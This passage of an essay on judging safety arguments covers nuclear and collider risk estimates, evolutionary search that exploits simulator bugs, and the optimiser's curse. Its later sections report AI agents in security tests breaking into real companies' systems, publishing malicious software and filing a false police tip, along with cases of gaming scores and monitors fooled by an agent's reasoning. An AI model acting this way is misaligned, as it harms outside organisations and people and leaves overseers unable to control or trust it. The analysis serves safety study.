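"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" could not rule out some more complicated way of burning, and it warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere disastrously. Because the argument was complex and lacked good measurements, the paper called further work "highly desirable". By then the United States had exploded its first nuclear bomb, in July 1945, without those measurements.

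Researchers obtained the missing data in the early 1950s with an accelerator at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. One of them, Alexander Zucker, recalled that for security reasons nobody told them directly why the data were needed. Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen nuclei fused less readily than assumed in 1946. They add that a bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees, at which the nuclei rarely overcome their repulsion.

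In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reexamined the problem and concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances. They calculated that igniting an ocean would require water with twenty times its actual share of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and an explosion of 20 million megatons, more than a million times the yield of Castle Bravo.

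### Why one judgement held and the other failed

Lithium-7 and nitrogen are both light, stable nuclei, so the claims that they will burn in a nuclear explosion sound equally likely to someone who doesn't know their reaction rates. Whether either one matters depends on those rates, which the physicists had to measure or estimate.

The two calculations treated uncertain reaction rates in opposite ways. To forecast Bravo's yield, the designers assumed that lithium-7 would contribute almost nothing, so any error in that assumption could only make the true yield higher. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set the fusion rate of nitrogen about as high as it could go. The Oak Ridge measurements showed that this rate was too high, which strengthened the case against ignition. The Bravo designers were not simply careless, since a forecast is supposed to give the most likely value, and the actual yield stayed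 below their separate upper limit. But only that upper limit was suitable for deciding how far away people should be.

Exaggeration protects against errors in the processes an analyst has listed, but not against a process missing from the list. The people running Bravo had a policy of protecting personnel against the largest possible yield, which kept the aircraft at a safe distance. The policy did not help the people of Rongelap, because the forecasters had neglected most of the fallout that would reach them. The 1946 report did check for omissions, for instance by considering hydrogen as well as nitrogen because an explosion over the sea might raise clouds of steam. But nobody can prove such a list complete by rereading it, and automated searches sometimes find effects that no designer had listed.

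### When the argument for safety may be wrong

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that this is really the chance of disaster *if the report's argument is sound*. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound, and write P(X|A) for the probability of X given A. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

The first term is the risk that remains if the argument is right, and the second is the risk that comes from its being wrong. Take a stated risk of 10⁻⁹, a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is:

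P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶.

The result is about one in a million, a thousand times the stated risk. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so a smaller stated risk in the first term barely lowers the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the collider physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. Replacing 10⁻⁹ with 10⁻⁴⁰ in the example lowers the total by 0.1%.

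A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in leading journals. They also cite studies in which hospital staff got 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depended on getting them right. Neither figure applies directly to a physics report that many experts have checked. But Castle Bravo was a high-stakes physics project staffed by experts, and it had a serious flaw.

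To find out where an argument might fail, they divide it into theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed in its theory, because physicists of his time did not know about radioactive heat. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through an error of calculation, when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. If T, M and C mean that the theory is adequate, the model is adequate and the calculation is correct, then the chance that all three hold is

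P(T, M, C) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C),

provided that slips in the arithmetic have nothing to do with the quality of the theory or the model.

A flawed argument may have overstated a risk as easily as understated it if the stated risk is, say, 30%. But if the stated risk is one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower and could be much higher. Another objection is that the formula would rule out every action, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and we should take the report's 10⁻⁹ at face value, the overall estimate is still about 10⁻⁷.

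The formula follows from the rules of probability, but P(X|not A) is hard to estimate. The one in a thousand in the example is a guess, and the answer depends on it almost entirely. If we guess one in a million instead, the total drops to about 2 × 10⁻⁹, only twice the stated risk. When an argument for safety fails, we are left with roughly the risk we would have estimated without it. An argument that exaggerates the danger at every step, as the one about nitrogen did, can contain several mistakes and still reach the right conclusion, so P(X|not A) is lower for it than for an argument built on best guesses.

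### Particle colliders and the evidence from cosmic rays

Particle colliders smash atomic nuclei or their constituents together at nearly the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in New York and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva opened, people asked whether the collisions could destroy the Earth.

Ord and colleagues describe three proposed ways a particle collision could cause a catastrophe. If empty space is not in its lowest energy state, a collision could tip it into a lower one, in a bubble that would spread at the speed of light. A collision might instead make a clump of "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary nuclei into more of itself. Or it might make a tiny black hole that swallowed the planet. Like the burning of the air, each would be an amplifier with an enormous supply of fuel, but the theory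 behind these three was much less settled.

Physicists therefore looked for evidence that did not depend on the theory. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been striking the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, many of them with far more energy than any collider can supply. If such collisions destroyed whatever they happened in, the Moon and the visible stars would be gone. This bounds the risk even from mechanisms nobody has thought of, as long as cosmic-ray collisions resemble collider collisions in the relevant ways.

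Cosmic-ray collisions and collider collisions differ in one respect that might matter. When a cosmic ray hits a nucleus at rest, whatever it makes keeps moving at great speed and may pass through the target harmlessly. A head-on collision between two beams can leave a product almost at rest. The 1999 analysis behind RHIC's safety report therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with one another in open space. Magnetic fields would slow any strange matter these collisions made, and new stars would absorb it and be destroyed, so the observed number of exploding stars limits how often this can happen. The resulting estimate of the risk was less than 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year.

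Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in this argument. If each has a one in ten thousand chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimate.

The RHIC argument had a gap. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Even if such catastrophes were common, everyone able to ask the question would be living on a planet that had escaped them. They corrected for this and found a risk below 10⁻¹² a year. The same problem affects anyone who argues that nuclear tests can't ignite the air because they never have, but not the Oak Ridge measurements, which would have come out the same however lucky we had been.

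In their 2008 LHC report on black holes, Mangano and Steven Giddings made three successive arguments. The first was that several physical theories predict that tiny black holes would evaporate immediately. If those theories are wrong, cosmic rays have presumably been making stable black holes all along. Electrically charged ones would have stopped inside the Earth, so the Earth's survival shows that they are harmless. Only a black hole that quickly lost its charge could have passed through unnoticed. The second argument was that black holes that do not evaporate probably could not lose their charge either.

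The third argument assumed that the first two failed. White dwarfs and neutron stars, the dense remains of dead stars, would stop even a neutral black hole. A black hole able to consume the Earth within the planet's natural lifetime would consume these stars much faster, yet astronomers observe old white dwarfs and neutron stars. This evidence also largely avoids the problem Tegmark and Bostrom raised, because we would survive the loss of a distant white dwarf and could notice that such stars were missing.

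If each of the three arguments had an independent one in a thousand chance of failing, all three would fail together once in a billion cases. They are not fully independent, because the same physicists applied much of the same physics in all of them. Ord and colleagues accept that the three together are much stronger than any one alone, but in 2008 they still did not think the report should settle the matter. They calculated that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the report had a one in ten thousand chance of being flawed, then the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a chance that low without a further argument.

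Much of that argument rests on cosmic rays. They have caused similar collisions for billions of years, and that evidence would still hold if one step of the report were wrong, so 0.15% looks more cautious than bold. Designers of a new kind of bomb have no such natural record to consult.

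## Evolved circuits and simulated creatures: what automated search finds in the world and in faulty models

The physicists who assessed bombs and colliders could check only the processes they had thought of. An evolutionary algorithm can find physical effects that its authors ignored, because nobody has to understand why a design works. The program starts with many random designs, measures how well each one performs, makes slightly altered copies of the better ones, and repeats the measuring and copying. If it measures the designs in a simulation, it can just as easily find effects that don't exist in the real world.

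### A circuit that tells two tones apart

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson let such a program configure a real chip called a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can change. Thompson used a corner of 10 by 10 cells. A string of 1,800 bits set what each cell did and which neighbours it was connected to, so there were 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possible strings, or about 10⁵⁴².

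The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone, holding its output at 5 volts for one and at zero for the other. An engineer would normally add a clock, or a resistor and a capacitor, to measure time, but Thompson provided neither. A signal passes through a cell in less than five nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

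The program began with 50 random strings. It loaded each one into the chip, fed in ten half-second bursts, five of each tone in random order, and recorded the average output voltage. A string's score was the difference between its average outputs for the two tones. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. To make the other 49, the program picked parents by rank, so that the best string had, on average, twice as many offspring as one ranked in the middle. It usually spliced two parents together, and it flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each new string. Each test took about five seconds, and 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. That makes 250,000 tests, a tiny fraction of the 10⁵⁴² possible strings.

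The best circuit of the first generation put out a constant 5 volts whatever the tone. After 220 generations the best one mostly copied its input to its output, and by generation 2,550 the output had waveforms that Thompson thought "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". The last visible errors disappeared at around generation 4,100. This gradual improvement depended on how the circuits were scored. In earlier attempts Thompson had counted only whether the output was above or below a threshold, and the search made no progress because small improvements didn't raise the score.

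To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed them at constant values one after another and kept each change that did no harm. The circuit needed only 32 cells. Several of these had no connected path to the output, yet fixing one of them made the circuit much worse. Thompson suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the shared power wiring or electromagnetic coupling. Human designers avoid such effects because digital circuits are predictable only when cells influence each other through their wires alone.

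The circuit worked best in the conditions in which it had evolved. When Thompson loaded it into another corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, but 100 more generations there produced a perfect circuit again. The original circuit also did worse on other chips of the same type. The chip had stayed between 26 and 36 °C during evolution, and the circuit worked perfectly in that range. When a light bulb warmed the chip to 43 °C, the output for the faster tone began to drop out briefly. When open windows cooled it to 23.5 °C, the output for the slower tone became unsteady.

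### The evolved radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a search that also used physics from outside the circuit. The search had to connect ten transistors into an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal, in this case at 25,000 cycles a second. Oscillators usually use a capacitor to set their timing, but the search had none available. Ten transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so the score also rewarded any strong output, even noise, to give the search a starting point.

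Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They used the tracks of the circuit board as an aerial to pick up radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, and amplified them. These signals were stable enough to pass for an oscillation during the two-millisecond test. In earlier experiments, circuits had worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because they used it as a path to ground. One group of oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

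The radio was useless as an oscillator because the score did not reward quite what the experimenters wanted. But the circuits really did receive radio waves. Reception was what the opening section calls an unseen capability, in this case of ten transistors and a circuit board. Thompson's cells without wires were another example, and both turned up in a rich domain.

Bird and Layzell argue that no simulation could have produced the radio, because a simulation includes only the effects that seem relevant to its writer, and nobody would have thought to include the computer on the next desk. They also simulated their successful oscillators, with all the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuits, but the simulated versions did not oscillate.

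### Free energy in simulated water

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 researchers' accounts of surprising results from searches inside simulations. In one of the oldest, from the early 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of blocks and scored them on how well they swam. His program calculated motion in small time steps, a method that works well for slow movements but builds up errors for fast ones. Creatures evolved that twitched small body parts very quickly, and the errors gave them energy from nowhere, which let them swim at impossible speeds.

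In a later simulator for soft robots, the program saved computing time by using longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. The search produced creatures of only a few cells, which sank slightly into the ground between steps. The program pushed them out with a corrective force, which gave them the energy to vibrate across the ground.

William Punch used an evolutionary algorithm to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and a group of physicists supplied the formula for the forces between the atoms. The arrangement that scored best put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected the formula, but the next result broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

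A swimmer can't get energy from nothing by twitching in real water, so no amount of engineering would make these tricks work outside the program. Sims's search found them the same way Thompson's found his circuit, by keeping whatever scored well, but Sims's scores came from a program with a mistake in it rather than from a physical chip.

An outlandish result from a simulator can be correct. Lehman and colleagues also describe a search for ways in which a damaged six-legged robot could walk. One category required that its feet never touch the ground, and the team expected no gait to qualify. The search found one that is physically possible, in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The carbon atoms are easy to dismiss because everyone knows that atoms can't share a point, but often the only way to tell a discovery from a bug is to test it in the real world.

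### Simulators that learn from data

People wrote the physics in those older simulators. Many engineers now train a neural network, called a world model, to predict what will happen next from recordings of a robot or a game, and use it as the simulator. They then train a policy, the rule that turns what a robot senses into what it does, on the events that the world model generates.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2018 collection, retells an early case. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a player for the video game Doom entirely inside a world model of the game, where monsters threw fireballs at it. In some early runs the player moved in ways that kept the simulated monsters from ever shooting and made fireballs vanish as they formed, which no move can do in the real game.

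Newer models still have this problem. The survey *World Models* (2026) calls the exploitation of model errors a central concern. *WoVR* (2026) describes it in robots that learn from imagined video. Over a long imagined run, small errors accumulate until the video still looks plausible but is physically wrong, and it may show the robot succeeding at a task it would have failed. A policy trained on such runs gets better at producing these false successes.

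The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026). Singh rebuilt a published world model of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, from 200 seconds of recorded walking, and trained policies inside several versions of it. The policies fell in at most 0.2% of episodes inside the world models, but in all 80 episodes when Singh ran them in a conventional physics program. The recording contained no falls, so the world models had no examples of falls to learn from. Inside the models, the policies' states and commands also lay about seven times further from the recorded data than those of a policy that walked properly. Singh tested nothing on a real robot, and the physics program is itself an approximation, but the difference in fall rates is too large to blame on small inaccuracies in that program.

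Singh's results also suggest that a more accurate world model may not solve the problem. He took the original researchers' released model, in which policies did learn to walk, and trained 18 copies of it a little further on data from the physics program. All 18 predicted both the next step and the next eight steps better than the original did, but in 13 of them, most of the policies trained inside failed to walk. A model's average accuracy on recorded walks is a poor guide to its accuracy in the unusual states that a policy visits during training.

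*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a mathematical reason not to expect a complete cure. It calls a world model exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that π is better in the model and π′ is better in the world. Writing J for the total reward that a policy can expect, with later rewards counting for less, this means

J_model(π) > J_model(π′) and J_world(π′) > J_world(π).

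The paper proves that such a pair exists whenever policies can vary continuously, unless the model ranks all policies correctly or all policies score the same. The theorem does not show that a search will find the pair, or that the wrong policy is much worse than the right one.

A second theorem limits the cost. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, the policy looks about H steps ahead, and the model's probabilities for what follows any action are off by at most δ. Then the model and the world cannot disagree about two policies by more than ε in both directions if

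H < √(ε/δ).

With δ at 0.001 and a horizon of 10 steps, such a disagreement can be at most about 0.1, or 1% of the largest possible total. With 100 steps, the limit is about 10, or 10% of the largest possible total. Planning ten times as far ahead therefore raises the limit a hundredfold. These are worst-case limits, so the actual disagreement may be much smaller.

### The optimiser's curse

Errors in a model do more damage when a program searches harder, even if the errors are no larger and the model is right on average. Suppose a program estimates the value of 100 plans, all worth exactly zero, and picks the plan with the highest estimate. The estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of them lie between −1 and 1. Fewer than 1% of such errors exceed 2.5, but there is nearly an even chance that the highest of the 100 does.

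For n errors that follow the normal bell curve, the expected size of the largest is

E(max) = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

where the integral runs over all values of x, φ is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ is the probability that an error falls below x. For 100 plans this comes to about 2.5, and for 10,000 plans to about 3.9. The winning plan is still worth zero in both cases. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006.

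The curse can also hide a good plan. If one plan truly worth 2 is added to 100 worthless plans, with the same random error in its estimate, it gets the highest estimate about 32% of the time. Among 10,000 worthless plans, it does so only about 4% of the time, because more of them can get a lucky estimate. A program that considers a hundred times as many options therefore ends up with a worse plan on average.

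This result depends on the extra plans all being worthless, which is often untrue. If the true values of the plans vary as much as the errors do, the best-looking of 100 plans appears to be worth 3.5 but is really worth 1.8 on average. The best-looking of 10,000 appears to be worth 5.4 but is really worth 2.7. In this case, searching harder finds better plans on average, although it also widens the gap between apparent and real value. Stronger search gives the worst results when the real gains run out before the errors do, because any further increase in score must then come from an error. This often happens in simulators. Water resistance limits how fast any creature can swim, but nothing similar limits the speed that a bug can produce.

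Search also tends to pick plans whose value the model estimates least accurately. Suppose a program compares 10,000 worthless plans, and the model's estimates have a standard error of 0.1 for the 9,900 familiar plans and 1 for the 100 unfamiliar ones. The best familiar plan will appear to be worth about 0.39 and the best unfamiliar one about 2.5. The program will almost always pick an unfamiliar plan, though only 1% of the plans are unfamiliar. Singh's walking policies fit this pattern, since they were far from the data and the predictions about falling were wrong.

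Dharna and colleagues describe a stronger method finding an error that weaker ones had missed. In the game NetHack, players have to find a character called the Oracle deep in a dungeon. A new agent, guided partly by a language model, was scored as reaching the Oracle in 40% of its games, far more than earlier programs, without ever leaving the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mold, which causes hallucinations in the game, and waited until a nearby monster happened to look like the Oracle. The program that checked for success did not distinguish this hallucination from the real Oracle. The researchers suspected that better exploration had led the agent to a rare part of the game that earlier programs never reached.

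*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) goes further and overstates the case by asserting that a powerful optimiser will inevitably exploit the tiniest inaccuracies. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual rewards for a program that learned to swing up a simulated two-part pendulum, and found only small differences. The program planned a short way ahead and replanned at every step, so its errors had little time to grow.

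### How a plan that cannot work does harm

A man who wrongly believes there is gold under his land will find none, however well he digs. He loses an afternoon if he digs in an open field, but if he digs under the wall of his house, the wall may come down. The damage depends on where he digs and how much earth he moves, not on whether the gold is there.

Plans from a faulty simulator can also fail harmlessly or dangerously. A robot built like one of Sims's swimmers would twitch in the water without going anywhere, and nobody would be hurt. A more dangerous example in Lehman and colleagues' collection is software that Robert Feldt evolved in 1997 to stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks onto a cable attached to two drums, and the software decides how hard to brake the drums. Almost at once the search produced programs that seemed to stop even heavy bombers without any strain.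 They braked so hard that the number for the force became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle landing. On a real ship, the same software would have braked as hard as the machinery allowed, endangering the cable, the aircraft and the pilot.

Feldt investigated because the results looked too good, and nobody installed the software. Another experiment had a real, though small, side effect. A program called GenProg evolved repairs for faulty software and scored each candidate by comparing its output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files without fixing the software. With nothing left to compare against, the test gave perfect scores to that candidate and all the others.

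Whether a plan of this kind merely fails or does serious harm depends first on how much force the attempt uses and whether it can release energy stored nearby. An attempt that uses little force and can't release such energy can do little damage, whatever the planner believes. Thompson, for example, could try a quarter of a million designs, most of them nonsense, without risking his chip. Its internal connections run in one direction only, so no configuration could join two outputs together and damage it.

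It also matters whether the actor can find out that the plan is failing in time to stop. Somebody who first tries the brakes on a bomber with a crew will notice too late that they lock, which a test on an empty trolley at walking speed would have shown safely. Large imagined gains discourage such patient testing because they seem to justify moving fast and committing a lot at once.

The optimiser's curse can lead an actor to accept real harm for a plan that has no benefit. Suppose a program carries out a plan whenever the estimated benefit is greater than the harm, and suppose it estimates the harm perfectly. If it picks the best-looking of 10,000 worthless plans, with an estimated benefit of 3.9, it will accept almost 3.9 units of harm for no benefit. With only 100 plans to choose from, it would have accepted no more than about 2.5. In practice its estimates of harm will contain errors too,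 and the search will then favour plans whose harm it has underestimated.

A false belief does not make the actor stronger, though. Feldt's software could not have braked harder than the drums allowed. An engineer can put an upper limit on the damage by ignoring the imagined benefit and working out what the machinery can do at full power and what it could set off around it. Like the limit set by a bomb's fuel, this limit holds whatever the mistake is.

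### What testing, second opinions and caution miss

Testing designs in the real world avoids the simulator's errors. *The Open Ant* (2026), which describes a robot for research on learning, reports that policies exploited the simulator in early experiments, and that learning directly on the robot avoided the problem. But the robot gradually wore holes in its feet while it learned. Real tests have physical consequences, and some are unacceptable, such as detonating a bomb to find out whether it can ignite the air.

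Real tests also cover only the conditions in which someone runs them, so a circuit that passes every test may still depend on a soldering iron across the room. Thompson planned to evolve circuits on about ten chips at once, from different batches and at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a design could not succeed by relying on the quirks of one chip. He acknowledged that no set of tests could include every combination of conditions. A test can also measure the wrong thing, as Midgley's guinea pig test did.

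Checking plans with a second model takes fewer resources. Suppose one model picks the best of 10,000 worthless plans and a second model, with unrelated errors, then evaluates it. The second estimate will be zero on average, because the second model's errors played no part in the choice. Weather forecasters compare models for a similar reason. The benefit shrinks if the search can continue until a plan passes both models, because it then selects for the second model's errors too. If passing requires a score above 2, about 2.3% of worthless plans will pass the second model by chance, so a program that submits 44 of its top-scoring plans can expect one to pass.

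Two models may also make the same errors. The world model that Singh audited contains five predictors and uses the disagreement between their predictions as a measure of uncertainty. The predictors learn from the same data and share most of their network. If that data includes no falls, all five can easily predict that the robot won't fall. Singh found that the predictions did differ more where the errors were larger, so the measure was good at ranking predictions, but it understated the size of the errors. The true outcome should lie within one predicted standard deviation about 68% of the time, but it did so only 4.6% of the time.

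Running a policy already known to walk inside each simulator was a better check. If the policy stumbled, the simulator was probably wrong. This check ranked Singh's simulators well by whether new policies trained in them would walk, while short-range accuracy ranked them partly backwards. But the check requires a policy that somebody already trusts, and a team working on something entirely new won't have one.

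The last common safeguard is to penalise plans the model is uncertain about. *HaWMPO* (2026) scores the reliability of each imagined robot run and penalises the least reliable parts, although the scorer is also a model and can be mistaken. The size of the penalty is hard to set. When Singh penalised disagreement between the predictors, one policy stood still and another fell in every episode. In a different simulator, the penalty outweighed any reward for walking, and the policy learned to end each imagined episode as soon as it began.

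Even a well-chosen penalty on unfamiliar plans discourages real discoveries as well as false ones. A rule that rejected every design no engineer could explain would have rejected Sims's swimmers and Thompson's circuit.

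## AI agents in 2026: real harm from false beliefs about the surroundings

In 2026, several AI agents treated the real world as a simulation and did harm by breaking into the systems of real organisations during security tests. An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by itself for many steps, using tools such as a web browser. These agents were versions of Claude, a model made by Anthropic.

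The tests were capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside firm, Irregular. A tester hides a piece of secret information, the flag, on a machine, and the agent has to break in and retrieve it. Anthropic uses such tests to learn what a model could do for an attacker, so it switches off the filters that stop its public models from helping with break-ins. The instructions told each agent that it had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The instructions also did not say which systems the agent was allowed to attack.

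On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company checked 141,006 test runs and within two days found three incidents that nobody had noticed at the time. Anthropic could reach only two of the three victims at first, and neither had detected anything.

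The search missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as severe. In September it published a longer analysis of all four incidents, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

### The four break-ins

Claude Mythos 5's task was to break into a fictional company. It soon reached the real internet and spent most of the run trying to publish malicious software on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. It noticed that PyPI's defences looked like the real site's, and wrote that attacking the real PyPI would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was probably simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which was correct.

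PyPI's security systems removed the software less than an hour after it went online, but 15 outside systems ran it. One of them leaked its login details, which the agent used to enter a security company's live database. The agent was preparing another malicious package when its time ran out.

In a test, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 actions without success, it found a real company with nearly the same name and attacked that instead. It wrote that the website and its users were real, but assumed they were part of the exercise because it could reach them and the name matched. It downloaded user records, deleted an account and stopped only when the site no longer responded. The same company was also attacked in three other runs of the test. In July, Anthropic considered the damage the most serious among the three cases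 it then knew about.

The third agent, an unreleased research model, lost its target when the test system automatically shut that machine down after 24 hours. The agent went looking for the target and spent a long time testing whether the internet was real. It found genuine security certificates but gave more weight to oddities, such as replies that seemed to arrive too fast, and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet. It assumed neighbouring machines were other contestants' exercises, broke into one company's systems, downloaded files and left a remote-control script. It stopped when it later recognised the name of a real company.

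In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but a configuration error had disabled the command for doing so. The agent then entered an outside organisation's machine, collected passwords, changed settings and read personal information about one person. It raised the possibility that the machine had nothing to do with the exercise in only about 1% of its written reasoning. The run ended when the agent reached the limit on how much text it could process.

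Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

### How far ignorance explains the break-ins

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the instructions had misled the models. In September, it withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed, because it had based those claims only on what the models wrote.

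Its researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run in isolation. The copies judged that 79% of the evidence came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified such evidence as real in about 1% of its actions.

The researchers also replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. When they added stronger signs of a real network at the point where Mythos 5 committed to the upload, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead in about 45% of replays either way. Only a line stating that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading by that route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload in 22% of replays. Since stronger signs of a real network did not make the model less likely to go ahead, ignorance is at most part of the explanation.

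Opus 4.7 lacked a different fact, whether it had permission to access the site. Further proof that the company was real barely changed its behaviour. A banner forbidding access cut the share of replays in which it touched the site from about 69% to 23%, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero.

In one replay, a researcher asked Mythos 5 how likely its target was to be real, and it answered 5%. When the researcher asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2%. Even an honest and accurate estimate of 5% would not have justified the attack, because an agent that accepts that risk will attack somebody real about 50 times in every 1,000 such decisions.

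Anthropic suggests that its models may tend to conclude that they are in a simulation because many of their training tasks are simulations. Suppose a model has met 999 simulated settings for every real one, and then sees evidence that is 100 times more likely in a real one. By Bayes' rule, the odds are still about ten to one in favour of a simulation. But the copies that judged most of the evidence to be real had the same training, so much of the error must have come from the run itself, including the false instruction and the model's commitment to a plan.

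A reminder of which systems were in scope worked much better when it was recent. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came right before its next action, but in 40% when it came three steps earlier.

The research model had a related weakness. When the researchers gave it unmistakable evidence that its targets were real, it never attacked them, but it always looked for others that might be simulated. Each new candidate is another chance to mistake a real system for a simulated one, much as the optimiser's curse favours plans that look better than they are because of errors. When the researchers gave the model a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, it gave up every time within four steps of finding its target gone.

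### A false tip to the police

AI agents can cause this kind of harm without any skill at breaking in. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes milder cases on real websites, some run by American government agencies. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on their own web tool. Anthropic judged the effects to be minimal.

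On 18 July Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not sending forms. One page had a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The model used the form to tell police that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. It had seen nobody, and the page contained no description.

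According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the police said the tip had been flagged as spam and never passed on for investigation. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". If the spam filter had let the tip through, detectives could have spent those two months following up a false tip.

### What kept the harm small

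The agents in the security tests knew a great deal about computers but were wrong about where they were or what they were allowed to do. They also had far more control than anyone intended. The testers were also wrong about the agents' surroundings, because they thought the connection was closed. A sealed test range that contains only fictional companies has a very low severity cap. With the connection open, the cap depended on every poorly protected system an agent could reach.

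Limited access prevented some of the harm. The agents got in through simple weaknesses, such as bad passwords, so well-defended systems were probably safe from these particular attempts. Ordinary checks on new accounts also slowed Mythos 5, which spent more than 1,300 of its roughly 1,900 actions looking for an email address and a phone number that PyPI would accept. Limits on task length gave less protection than one might expect, because the runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and two ended only because the agent reached a limit on time or text.

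Automatic filters removed the package and caught the police tip. Some of the damage was reversible, since a company can change a stolen password, but nobody can be sure of recovering copied personal data. Anthropic found no sign that the agents pursued any goal other than the flag, hid their tracks or worked together. An agent trying to cause damage with the same access could have done much more.

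Luck also limited the harm. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that ran the malicious package belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolated environments to inspect them. Nobody had registered the package's name before, so few other people had reason to install it.

The research model's decision to stop was also lucky. When researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each further ten actions, it would have taken about 120 more actions to reach an even chance of stopping. If the chances were strongly linked, it might never have stopped.

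### What changed afterwards

Anthropic paused outside security tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes monitors that end a task in real time and alert a person. The company also set requirements for outside testers and began an independent review with METR. In October it cut live internet access in all its internal tests, according to Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026).

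Adding monitors may not solve the problem, because a monitor can repeat the agent's mistake. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 record, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the agent's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. It flagged about 50% when that reasoning was removed. Anthropic reports that its newer blocking monitors reliably catch such behaviour.

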